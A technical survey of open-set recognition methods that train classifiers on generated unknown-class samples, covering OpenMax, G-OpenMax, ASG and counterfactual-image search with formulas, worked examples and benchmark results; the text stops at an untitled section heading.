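# Training classifiers with generated unknown-class samples for open-set recognition

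## Open-set recognition and the idea of an extra class

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known classes while flagging inputs that belong to none of them. Known classes have labelled training data, while unknown classes appear only at test time. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish six species of fish may be given an image of a seventh. An ordinary classifier can only assign that image to one of the six known species. One group of methods addresses this by generating artificial examples of unknown classes and training the classifier on them, usually as an additional class.

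Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first formally defined open-set recognition in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), and the definition has changed little since. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), which applies an electronic nose to the odours of plant diseases, still defines the task as finding a function from sensor readings to the known classes plus the value "unknown". It evaluates the function by its error on known odours and by how well it separates known from unknown odours.

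Open-set recognition resembles two other tasks. Out-of-distribution detection also looks for unfamiliar inputs, but Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-world Machine Learning* that its test inputs usually come from an unrelated dataset, and that its scores mostly leave out accuracy on the known classes. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, distinguish open-set recognition from classification with a reject option, which assumes that every input belongs to a known class and rejects only the doubtful ones.

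### Why a softmax classifier must name a known class

A classifier for K classes computes one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's probabilities for the known classes always sum to 1, and it picks the class with the largest. It therefore assigns every possible input to a known class, and more training cannot change that.

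A classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses might give a photograph of a cat logits of 7, 5 and 4, which softmax converts to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. It might give a photograph of a truck logits of −3, −5 and −6. The evidence for every class is far weaker, but softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, which are the same, so the truck is also classified as a cat with 84% probability.

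The usual fix is to predict the top class only if its probability exceeds a threshold δ, and to label the input "unknown" otherwise. No δ works in the example because the two photographs get identical probabilities. Their largest logits, 7 and −3, would separate them, and Vaze, Han and colleagues recommend this maximum logit score in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021). The example is contrived, though, and known inputs do tend to get higher maximum probabilities than unknown ones.

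How well the threshold rule separates unknown inputs from known ones depends on the images. *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random unknown input scores as more "unknown" than a random known one. Guessing would give 0.5. With a small network, the rule scored 0.978 on handwritten digits, 0.886 on photographed house numbers and 0.677 on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Better-trained ordinary classifiers have since raised these figures.

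A threshold on softmax probability fails to reject some inputs. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) used "fooling" images, artificial patterns that people cannot recognise as anything but that a network assigns to a class with near certainty. In one example, a real photograph of the class got a softmax probability of 0.94 and the fooling image got 1.0. A natural image from an unknown class got 0.15, so a threshold would have rejected it. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult and colleagues (2019) make the general objection that "uncertain is not unknown". A blurred cat that might be a dog should get a low probability for both classes even though it belongs to a known class, while a truck may get a high probability for one of the known classes even though it belongs to none of them.

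### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues traced the trouble to the amount of space that a classifier assigns to its known classes. *Open space* is the region far from all training data, where nobody has grounds for assigning a label. *Open space risk* is the share of the space labelled "known" that lies in this region:

$$R_{\mathcal O}(f)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

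Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier recognises the input and 0 where it does not, $\mathcal O$ is the open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both the training data and the open space around them. Scheirer and colleagues wrote the formula for a single class of interest. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) extends it to several classes by taking the union of the regions the classifier assigns to each.

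A K-class softmax assigns the entire space to known classes, so $f$ is 1 everywhere. If the training data fill a ball of radius 1 and $S_o$ has radius 10, then 99% of the space labelled "known" is open space in two dimensions, and 99.9% in three. In the hundreds of dimensions of a typical network, it is practically 100%. Scheirer and colleagues derived the same ratio for a linear support vector machine, which divides the space with a flat boundary and labels everything on one side positive, however far away.

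Keeping the risk low is easy if the classifier recognises almost nothing. Their definition of open-set recognition therefore minimises a sum,

$$\arg\min_f\;\{R_{\mathcal O}(f)+\lambda_r R_\varepsilon(f)\},$$

in which $R_\varepsilon$ is the ordinary error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets the balance.

The formula is hard to use directly because someone has to decide what "far" means. One later definition, which *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) reviews, counts everything more than a distance r from every training sample as open space. Someone still has to choose r and the space in which to measure it. Bendale and Boult argued for measuring distance in a layer of the network, since pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows. Geng and colleagues call the formula a qualitative description, which seems fair. Generated samples might still help, because if they lie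 in open space and training drives $f$ to 0 on them, the formula's numerator shrinks.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax was the first method to apply these ideas to deep networks. It keeps the trained network unchanged and replaces its final softmax.

For each class, OpenMax averages the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution, which models extreme values, to the 20 largest distances between those vectors and their mean. The fitted distribution converts a new input's distance from the mean into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.

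At test time OpenMax takes the ten highest logits $v_j$ and multiplies each by a weight $\omega_j$, which is close to 1 for an input near the class mean and falls as the input looks more like an outlier. The correction is strongest for the top-ranked class. Whatever the weights remove goes to a new score for "unknown":

$$\hat v_j=\omega_j v_j,\qquad \hat v_0=\sum_j v_j(1-\omega_j)$$

If the top logit is 7 and its weight is 0.2, the revised logit is 1.4 and the remaining 5.6 is added to the unknown score. A softmax over all the revised scores then gives the final probabilities. OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" is the most probable class. It also still uses a threshold, and rejects the input if the highest probability is below it.

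Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 classes of the photograph collection ImageNet, 15,000 from 360 classes that the network had never seen, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of them correctly than softmax with its best threshold. Since OpenMax is especially good at rejecting fooling images, the gain on natural unknown classes was probably smaller than the total suggests. Neal and colleagues reimplemented OpenMax and also found little gain on natural unknown classes. AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.695 on the animals and vehicles, well within the spread between runs, and fell from 0.577 to 0.576 on a harder set.

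OpenMax also has trouble with unknown classes that resemble known ones. Bendale and Boult expected it to miss an unknown shark species when the known classes include other sharks, because the logit patterns are too similar. They proposed tuning its settings on a sample of unknown images, which is not allowed in a strict test. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, report that many later methods went back to thresholding softmax probabilities because the Weibull fitting was too laborious.

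### Learning the extra class

OpenMax computes its unknown score after training, from distances to the known classes. A network can instead learn "unknown" as a class like any other. In Neal and colleagues' formulation, the test set contains M classes, of which K are known, and the classifier has K+1 outputs. The last output should receive every input from the other M−K classes. For example, a classifier that knows six of the ten digits has seven outputs, and the other four digits all belong in the seventh. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) still labels its test data this way.

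Class K+1 has no training data. If the class stays empty, every training example pushes its score down, and the network learns never to predict it. The class therefore needs samples from another source.

One option is to train the extra class on real outliers, meaning data from outside the known classes. Geng and colleagues call these "known unknown classes" and note that training on them yields a model with an explicit "other" class. This works for things that can be listed in advance, but nobody can list everything, and a sample of foreign objects is little help in predicting the next one. Scheirer and colleagues quote a similar remark by Zhou and Huang, that "each negative example is negative in its own way". Boult and colleagues likewise consider a background class insufficient for truly unknown inputs. In the controlled setting that Vaze and colleagues describe, a method may not use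 extra data for training or for choosing a model, so the samples for class K+1 must be generated from the known classes.

Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the softmax unchanged, so Neal and colleagues fix the logit of the extra class at 0 and have the network output only the K ordinary logits. With a fourth logit of 0, the cat from the earlier example gets a probability of under 0.1% for "unknown", and the truck gets 94%. The extra class makes the probabilities depend on the overall level of the logits, which a plain softmax discards. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a truck's logits will be negative. The generated samples are meant to push the logits below zero in regions where no known image lies, and they help with the truck only if this effect extends to the regions where trucks fall.

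There is another way to train on the same samples, without an extra output. In uniform-target training the classifier keeps its K classes and learns to spread its probability evenly over them whenever it sees a generated sample $\tilde x$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(\tilde x)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and λ weights the second. For a K+1 classifier, the second term would be $-\log p_{K+1}(\tilde x)$. Zhu and colleagues describe the uniform loss as part of Outlier Exposure, which applies it to real outliers, but the formula is the same for generated samples.

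The choice between uniform targets and an extra class affects how the classifier can indicate an unknown input at test time. After uniform-target training, an unknown input is indicated by a low maximum probability, as in plain thresholding. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), by Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, describes a score for each approach. Outlier Exposure uses the negative of the maximum probability, while Neal and colleagues subtract the largest known-class probability from the probability of class K+1.

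A uniform target thus trains the classifier to give an unknown object the same output probabilities as an ambiguous object from a known class. Logits of 5, 5 and 5 satisfy this target just as well as −5, −5 and −5. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that methods like Outlier Exposure often make it harder to detect misclassified inputs from the known classes. An extra class can in principle separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, but the network must then learn to treat many unrelated things as one category.

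### Generators, encoders and latent codes

Most of the early methods get their samples from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The discriminator D sees real training images and generated ones and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that D takes for real. In the original version the two optimise one quantity in opposite directions:

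$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb E_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator's output D(x) is the estimated probability that x is real. Two GAN variants matter for open-set recognition. A conditional GAN also feeds the generator a class label, so a user can request a specific class, such as the digit 3. A Wasserstein critic replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score.

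Nearby latent codes usually give similar images, and gradually changing the code turns one image into another through plausible intermediate images. These intermediate images make a GAN attractive here, because an image halfway between a 3 and a 5 may look like convincing handwriting without being a digit.

A plain GAN only maps codes to images, so Neal and colleagues add an encoder $E$ that maps an image to its code. They train the encoder and generator together and include the reconstruction error $\lVert x-G(E(x))\rVert_1$ in the generator's loss, so that encoding and then decoding an image returns nearly the same image. They can then encode a real image, alter its code and decode the result.

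A GAN's training objective penalises any image that does not resemble the training data, so a perfect GAN trained on the known classes would produce only known classes, and its output would be useless as class K+1. Every method therefore has to pull the generator away from what it has learned, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, G-OpenMax, which mixes known classes. Salehi and colleagues list more general problems with GANs: unstable training, results that are hard to reproduce, and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Mode collapse is serious for class K+1 because the samples then cover only small patches of the open space.

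### The standard tests

Experimenters cannot test on classes that nobody knows, so they take a labelled dataset, hide some of its classes during training and include them in the test. Scheirer and colleagues described this approach, and Neal and colleagues later set up the splits that became standard.

Three of the tests use datasets with ten classes, six known and four unknown: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 take four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown ones from CIFAR-100, a more varied collection. To avoid overlap, the known classes in these two tests are all non-animals and the unknown ones are all animals. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of photographs, 20 known and 180 unknown. In Neal and colleagues' experiments, the images are 28 by 28 pixels for MNIST and 32 by 32 for the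 other datasets. Results are averages over five splits into known and unknown classes.

| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness, Geng and colleagues | Openness, Neal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 72.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% |

Most papers report AUROC. If $r(x)$ is the classifier's "unknown" score, AUROC is the probability that $r(x_u)>r(x_k)$ for a random unknown input $x_u$ and a random known input $x_k$. Suppose two known images score 0.1 and 0.4 and two unknown images score 0.3 and 0.9. The unknown image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on the proportion of unknown inputs, which cannot be known in advance.

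AUROC ignores whether the classifier gets the known classes right. Papers therefore also report closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class inputs labeled correctly with rejection switched off. *OpenAUC* (2022) argues that the two metrics are inconsistent, because closed-set accuracy still counts a known image as a success when the classifier labels it correctly but then rejects it. Its own metric compares pairs of one known and one unknown image, and credits a pair only if the unknown image is scored as more likely to be unknown and the known image gets the right label.

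The other common measure, macro-F1, does need a threshold. For each class i, precision is the share of inputs labelled i that truly belong to i, and recall is the share of true members of i that get the label. With $TP_i$, $FP_i$ and $FN_i$ for the correct, false and missed assignments, the version in *OpenAUC* averages both over the known classes and combines them:

$$P=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{TP_i}{TP_i+FP_i},\qquad R=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{TP_i}{TP_i+FN_i},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

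When macro-F1 is averaged over only the K known classes, unknown inputs affect it only as false positives of those classes, and they count the same as false positives from other known classes, such as a 3 misread as a 5. *OpenAUC* proves that, under a mild condition, for any classifier there is another with the same score that accepts every unknown input as known. Averaging over all K+1 classes, as Kong and Ramanan do on their *OpenGAN* poster, includes the precision and recall of rejection. Macro-F1 figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers average over the same classes.

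### Two formulas for openness

Papers often state how "open" a test is, and the same test can carry two different figures. Scheirer and colleagues defined openness from three counts, the classes in training, the classes in testing and the target classes that the system should identify:

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times|\text{training}|}{|\text{testing}|+|\text{target}|}}$$

An openness of 0 means a closed problem. With six known digits out of ten, openness is $1-\sqrt{12/16}$, or 13.4%, if only the six known classes count as targets, and $1-\sqrt{12/20}$, or 22.5%, if all ten do.

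Later authors each settled on one reading. Geng and colleagues noticed that the original formula can go negative, as it does with 3 target, 10 training and 15 testing classes, where it gives about −5%. They replaced the target count with the number of training classes, which gives $1-\sqrt{2K/(K+M)}$ and the lower figure. Neal and colleagues, citing Scheirer and colleagues, wrote $1-\sqrt{K/M}$, which gives the higher figure. Reported values of 13% and 22.5% may well come from the same experiment.

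Neither measure of openness is a good guide to difficulty. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests are equally open by either formula, yet Neal and colleagues' softmax threshold scored 0.978 on MNIST and 0.677 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR+50 is more open than TinyImageNet, but the same method scored 0.805 on CIFAR+50 and only 0.577 on TinyImageNet. Openness depends on the number of classes, not on how much the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Vaze and colleagues found that the choice of unknown classes matters much more than their number. For their ImageNet test, they built an "easy" and a "hard" set of unknown classes, according to how close in meaning the classes were to the 1,000 known ones. Each set has 1,000 classes, so the two have the same openness.

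## G-OpenMax: mixing the class codes of a GAN

The network behind OpenMax is trained only on known classes. In 2017, Ge and colleagues introduced G-OpenMax, which also trains the network on generated examples of an unknown class. They describe it as the first use of a GAN for open-set recognition. They used a conditional GAN to generate images from mixtures of known classes, such as 30% "3" and 70% "5", and used some of these images as training data for the unknown class, K+1.

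### The procedure

G-OpenMax has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, Net, on the K known classes.
2. Train a conditional GAN on the same images.
3. Feed the generator mixed class codes, and keep each image that Net does not assign to the heaviest class in its mixture.
4. Train a second classifier, NetG, on the known classes plus the kept images, which form class K+1.
5. Fit OpenMax's Weibull models to the logits of NetG, for all K+1 classes.

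In step 2, the class code is a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the requested class and a 0 for every other class. The generator and the discriminator both receive the code, so the discriminator can reject a realistic image of a 3 if the code stands for 5. The generator also receives a random noise vector, which controls everything other than the class, such as slant and stroke width.

Step 5 differs from the original OpenMax only in that NetG already has a logit for "unknown", so G-OpenMax doesn't have to build one from what the weights remove. It rejects inputs by the same rules as OpenMax.

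Class K+1 also has its own mean and Weibull model, both computed from generated images. So if a real unknown input looks unlike the generated ones, the correction lowers its "unknown" score too, and the threshold may be the only remaining way to reject it.

The procedure uses four networks: two classifiers, a generator and a discriminator. Jia (2020) notes in *Deep Learning and Open Set Malware Classification* that generating unknown samples generally requires a more complex architecture.

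### A worked mixture

The weights in a mixed code must sum to 1, as they do in an ordinary class code. Ge and colleagues draw all but the last from a distribution, for example a normal one, and choose the last to make up the total:

$$m_1,\dots,m_{K-1}\sim P,\qquad m_K=1-\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}m_i$$

Suppose the known classes are the digits 3, 5 and 7, and the two random draws are 0.6 and −0.3. The third weight is then 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the mixed code is

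$$m=0.6\,(1,0,0)-0.3\,(0,1,0)+0.7\,(0,0,1)=(0.6,\,-0.3,\,0.7)$$

The generator turns this code and a noise vector into an image. The digit 7 has the largest weight, so 7 is the image's nominal label. G-OpenMax discards the image if Net also classifies it as a 7, and adds it to class K+1 if Net classifies it as a 3 or a 5.

The formula allows negative weights, such as the −0.3 here. The three ordinary class codes are the corners of a triangle. Any weights that sum to 1 give a point in the plane of that triangle, but the point lies outside the triangle if any weight is negative. The mixture (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) therefore interpolates between the digits, while (0.6, −0.3, 0.7) extrapolates to a point beyond the line between 3 and 7, on the side away from 5.

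Mixing can easily extrapolate more often than it interpolates. If the draws come from a standard normal distribution, only about 7% of three-class mixtures fall inside the triangle, and with six classes, fewer than one mixture in 10,000 has no negative weight. Standard normal draws also favour whichever class comes last, because its weight averages 1 and the others average 0. Ge and colleagues leave the choice of distribution open, and a narrow one centred on 1/K would mostly interpolate.

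The GAN trains only on the corners of the triangle, so nothing in its training determines what the generator should produce for a mixed code. The method relies on the generator's output changing smoothly between the corners and for some distance beyond them.

### The assumption of shared features

Ge and colleagues expect a mixture of known classes to resemble an unknown class because they assume that unknown classes share the features of the known ones. In their example, an unknown input to a system trained on English or Chinese characters will probably be another character from the same group, so the system does not need to handle colour photographs. They explicitly exclude test objects from other datasets.

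Under this assumption, an unknown class is a new combination of familiar features. Mixing pixels does not combine them properly, because averaging two bird photographs produces a double exposure, not a third species. A conditional GAN might do better because it keeps the class separate from other properties of the image, so changing only the class code could produce a new shape in a realistic style.

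The assumption also limits what the method can generate. Geng and colleagues point out that the generated samples stay within a subspace of the known classes' space. For a fixed noise vector, a mixture of six digits can vary in only five independent directions, because the sixth weight follows from the others. Ge and colleagues consider this restriction desirable, and it may be for unfamiliar digits. But if the known classes are cats, dogs and horses, mixing them is unlikely to produce anything like a truck.

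### Results on digits, symbols and photographs

The MNIST digits suit the assumption best, since they all consist of a few pen strokes. Ge and colleagues used six digits as known classes and the other four to vary the openness of the test. Their generator, trained on the digits 2 to 7, produced some images that look like 8s and 9s, apparently as variants of 3 and 4. So mixing can produce images close to a real unknown class, at least when that class is built from the same parts as the known classes.

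HASYv2, a collection of handwritten symbols that includes Latin and Greek letters, was a harder test. From its 369 classes, Ge and colleagues took those with at least 500 images, and used 60 as known and 35 as unknown. They struggled to get a generator to converge on 60 classes, so they trained each generator on 20 randomly chosen ones and pooled the images, which meant that each image could mix features from at most 20 classes. Many of the mixtures were hard to interpret, some had stray dots in the background, and the poor quality limited the performance of the classifiers trained on them. Ge and colleagues had expected the generated samples to be more useful than on MNIST because the symbols were more varied.

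To see how much the generated samples contribute on their own, Ge and colleagues also tested G-SoftMax, a K+1 classifier with a plain softmax and a threshold instead of the Weibull step. It had a higher F-measure than the ordinary softmax classifier on both datasets, and its score fell much more slowly as openness increased. On MNIST, at an openness of 13%, it did about as well as OpenMax, which uses Weibull calibration but no generated samples. Combining the two methods gave a further gain, so their benefits are at least partly separate.

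G-OpenMax's main result is a gain of nearly ten percentage points over OpenMax in accuracy on unknown classes, with each method at its best threshold. This measure is generous because a stricter threshold always catches more unknown inputs, and accuracy on unknown classes does not show how many known inputs the classifier also rejects. A deployed system also has no unknown images for finding the best threshold.

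A separate experiment examined accuracy on known classes. Ge and colleagues increased the tail size, the number of extreme distances used to fit each Weibull model, which makes the classifier reject more inputs, both known and unknown. G-OpenMax remained more accurate than OpenMax on known classes at every tail size tested. The best tail size varied by dataset. Accuracy on unknown digits improved up to a tail size of 60, but large tails worked badly on HASYv2.

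Ge and colleagues tested the method on photographs by training a generator on ImageNet and repeating Bendale and Boult's experiment, but saw no obvious improvement. Some mixtures had unrealistic colours and shapes, and others looked like a single class. Neal and colleagues, who later reimplemented the method with a different generator, also found that it beat OpenMax on digits but not on CIFAR-10.

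Ge and colleagues attribute the poor results on ImageNet to the variety of its classes. The classes have few features in common, so the generator cannot separate the class from the rest of the image, and mixing class codes becomes little better than mixing pixels. This is plausible, but a weak generator would produce the same results, and theirs was a small network that already struggled with 60 classes of black-and-white symbols. The experiment does not show whether photographs lack the shared features that the method assumes or the GAN failed to learn them.

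### Does "misclassified" mean "unknown"?

Step 3 is meant to keep images that belong to no known class, but it tests only whether Net predicts the class with the largest weight. It can therefore keep images that belong to a known class and discard images that belong to none.

Suppose the weights for 3, 5 and 7 are 0.48, 0.02 and 0.50. The nominal label is 7, but the generator could easily produce a perfect 3. Net would correctly classify it as a 3, but the rule would count this as an error and add the image to the training data as an "unknown". Now suppose the image resembles no digit. Net still has to assign it a digit, and if that digit happens to be 7, G-OpenMax discards the image, even though it would be a useful unknown-class sample.

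The rule doesn't use Net's confidence. Neal and colleagues describe the original method as selecting images with a low probability of belonging to any known class, which is arguably what it should do. Their own version does this by keeping an image only if Net's highest probability is below 0.5. This would exclude the perfect 3 but still keep a 3 so badly drawn that it might be a 5.

A more recent study suggests that the rule can find useful samples even without mixing. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, classify drones by their radio signals, which they convert into images of frequency over time. Their data have 20 known classes and 5 unknown ones. They generate each signal from the code of a single known class and keep the signals that the first classifier gets wrong. They argue that these signals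 usually lie near a boundary between classes, where real unknown signals also tend to appear, though some might just be poor imitations of their own class.

They also change step 4 by freezing the layers that compute features and retraining only the final classification layer, whereas G-OpenMax retrains the entire network on the generated samples. Their variant recognised 96.1% of unknown signals, compared with 93.8% for OpenMax and 93.1% for G-OpenMax, with almost no change on known classes. These figures come from a single split with five unknown classes, so the small difference between G-OpenMax and OpenMax may not be meaningful.

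In their feature plots, the generated samples overlapped almost completely with the real unknown signals when layers were frozen, but formed an entirely separate cluster after full retraining. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fully retrained network can easily distinguish generated data from real data. If so, the network may learn to assign only GAN-generated signals to class K+1, and miss real signals from unfamiliar drones. This problem would remain even if step 3 selected its samples perfectly.

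### Two contemporaries: ASG and marginal denoising

Two other early methods also generate unknown samples, but neither mixes class codes. Yu, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Open-Category Classification by Adversarial Sample Generation*, do without a generator network and search for each sample directly. For each known class k, their method (ASG) starts with the training examples $D_k$ and builds up a set of generated negatives $D_k^-$, one point at a time:

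$$\arg\min_x\;P_D(x;\,D_k,\,D_k^-\cup\{x\})+\lambda_1P_1(x,D_k)+\lambda_2P_2(x,D_k^-)$$

The first term is the probability that x belongs to the class, according to a discriminator trained with x among the negatives. The penalty $P_1$ applies if x is too far from the nearest training example, and $P_2$ applies if x is too close to an earlier generated point. Together they spread the points around the edge of the class. ASG then trains one classifier per class and labels an input "unknown" if all of them reject it. With the digits 2, 3 and 5 as known classes and 100 training images of each, ASG had an F1 score of 0.933 on unknown digits, compared with 0.895 for ordinary support vector machines. With 1,000 images of each, the scores were 0.935 and 0.930. ASG also generates extra examples of the known classes, and Yu and colleagues credit these for much of its advantage on small datasets.

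*Open Set Recognition by Regularising Classifier with Fake Data* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2018) kept the generator but replaced the discriminator with an autoencoder that works on the classifier's features. The autoencoder learns to output features a set margin away from those of known images, and the generator learns to produce images whose features match that output. The classifier has no class K+1 and instead learns to maximise the entropy of its probabilities on generated images, which has the same optimum as uniform-target training. The generator suffered from mode collapse, but Jo and colleagues considered variety and realism unnecessary as long as the images helped the classifier.

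They compared their generator with simpler sources of samples, using entropy as the score for unknown inputs. The unknown inputs came from other datasets, with notMNIST (images of letters) used for the digits and CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC.

| Source of generated samples | MNIST against notMNIST | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.930 | 0.666 |
| Weighted sums of training images | 0.976 | 0.671 |
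| Ordinary GAN, latent codes from a wider range than in training | 0.987 | 0.641 |
| Jo and colleagues' generator | 0.987 | 0.729 |

Only the specially trained generator helped much on photographs, where the ordinary GAN made results worse. On digits, even weighted sums of pixels helped a good deal. G-OpenMax's success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence for mixing class codes in particular, since cruder samples may have worked there too.

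## Counterfactual images: searching near training examples

G-OpenMax mixes known classes and keeps some of the images that the classifier gets wrong. Neal and colleagues instead start from a single real training image and alter it as little as possible until the classifier no longer recognises it as any known class. They call the result a counterfactual image and train a K+1 classifier on 6,400 of them. Oza and Patel (2019) named the method OSRCI (open-set recognition using counterfactual images) in *C2AE*, and later papers adopted the name.

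### Lewis's kangaroos

A counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if something false were true. Neal and colleagues adopt the interpretation of the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Counterfactuals* (1973) uses the example "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". For Lewis, this is a claim about the possible worlds in which kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise resemble ours as closely as possible. Worlds in which the kangaroos also have crutches are irrelevant, because they differ from ours more than necessary.

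Neal and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. A latent code z stands for a state of affairs, and the distance between two codes measures how much the states differ. A function $C_p(z)$ returns 1 if the statement p is true of the state and 0 otherwise. Starting from the actual state $z_0$, the nearest state in which p holds is the solution of

$$\min_{z^*}\;\lVert z_0-z^*\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_p(z^*)=1$$

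If $z_0$ encodes a photo of the house number 5 and p is "this digit is a 3", the solution should be a 3 that keeps as much of the original as possible. Neal and colleagues generated such images for house numbers and handwritten digits, and different originals produced clearly different versions of the same target digit.

For open-set recognition, p becomes "this image belongs to no known class". Requiring the smallest possible change puts the generated images just outside the known classes. Neal and colleagues compare them to the support vectors of a support vector machine, the few training points nearest the boundary, which alone determine its position. If the comparison holds, generated images surrounding the known classes could also separate them from unknown classes that look nothing like the generated images. This depends on an assumption close to that of G-OpenMax, that known and unknown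 classes share one latent space.

### Training the encoder, generator and critic

The search needs a way to turn images into codes and back. The encoder E and the generator G provide it, and a Wasserstein critic D scores how real an image looks. Training alternates between two losses:

$$L_D=\sum_x D(G(E(x)))-D(x)+P(D)$$

$$L_G=\sum_x \lVert x-G(E(x))\rVert_1-D(G(E(x)))$$

The critic minimises $L_D$ by giving high scores to real images x and low scores to their reconstructions G(E(x)). The term P(D) penalises the critic when its gradient's length differs from 1 at points between real and reconstructed images, which keeps its scores from growing without limit. The encoder and generator together minimise $L_G$. Its first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and its second rewards reconstructions that the critic scores highly.

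The reconstruction error is meant to prevent mode collapse, since a generator that can produce only a handful of images cannot reproduce a whole training set. But both losses, as written, use only codes from real training images. The search then moves to codes that no training image produced. The quality of the resulting images depends on how smoothly the generator behaves between and beyond its training codes. G-OpenMax relies on the same smoothness for its mixed class codes.

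Alongside these three networks, Neal and colleagues train an ordinary K-class classifier, $C_K$, with the usual cross-entropy loss.

### The search

No function can test whether an image truly belongs to an unknown class, so Neal and colleagues use the classifier as a substitute. They replace the strict condition with a penalty:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\lVert z-E(x)\rVert^2+\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp C_K(G(z))_i\Big)$$

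Here $C_K(G(z))_i$ is the classifier's logit for class i on the decoded image. The first term keeps the code close to that of the original image x. The second is the negative log-probability of an extra class whose logit is always 0, since a softmax that includes such a class gives it the probability

$$p_{K+1}=\frac{e^0}{e^0+\sum_i e^{C_K(G(z))_i}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_i e^{C_K(G(z))_i}}$$

With three known classes, the second term works out as follows for four sets of logits.

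| Logits of the known classes | $1+\sum_i e^{C_i}$ | Probability of "unknown" | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 59.3 | 1.7% | 4.08 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 446.2 | 0.2% | 6.10 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 25% | 1.39 |
| (−2, −2, −2) | 1.4 | 71% | 0.34 |

Moving from the first row to the last lowers the second term by 3.74. The move therefore lowers the sum of the two terms if the squared distance between the codes is below 3.74, which means a distance below about 1.9.

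Neal and colleagues describe their target as an image on which the classifier has low confidence, but their formula favors images that give little evidence for any class over images that give strong evidence for several. In the second row, logits of (5, 5, 5) produce the lowest possible confidence under an ordinary softmax, yet the formula rates that image as even less "unknown" than a confidently classified one.

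The search runs gradient descent on the code, with the weights of all the networks fixed. At each step, the generator decodes the code into an image, the classifier scores it, and the gradient of the objective flows back through both networks to the code. The second term pushes each logit down in proportion to that class's probability. For logits of (4, 1, 0), the probabilities are 92%, 5% and 2%, so the term acts almost entirely on the top class. Its effect weakens as the logits fall, and the distance term increasingly pulls the code back towards its starting point.

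The descent runs for a fixed number of steps, regardless of the image it produces. In a simplified example script that Neal and colleagues published for handwritten digits, each image's code has 20 numbers and the search takes 100 steps. The script keeps every code at a length of about 1 and averages the squared difference from the starting code over the 20 numbers, so the distance penalty can never exceed 0.2. The small number of steps probably does more than the penalty to keep the codes near their starting points.

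OSRCI adds every image the search produces to class K+1. Unlike G-OpenMax, it has no selection step, so if the search gets stuck and returns a clear image of a 3, that image becomes a training example of the unknown class.

### An extra class without extra parameters

Neal and colleagues use the constant logit of 0 again when they train the final classifier. It replaces an output with its own weights, which is possible because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a network gave three known classes logits of 6, 3 and 2 and the extra class a logit of 2, subtracting 2 from each would give 4, 1, 0 and 0 and leave the probabilities unchanged. Any K+1 classifier can therefore fix its last logit at 0 and still represent the same probabilities.

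This lets Neal and colleagues copy all the weights of $C_K$ into the new classifier, $C_{K+1}$, and continue training. Training on a generated image lowers every known-class logit, while training on a known-class image raises the logit for its own class and lowers the others.

The example script uses the appended zero logit only during the search. It trains the final classifier from scratch with a learned eleventh output, which adds only 51 parameters. The constant logit is probably more useful for letting training start from the copied weights than for saving parameters.

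### Why the search does not change pixels directly

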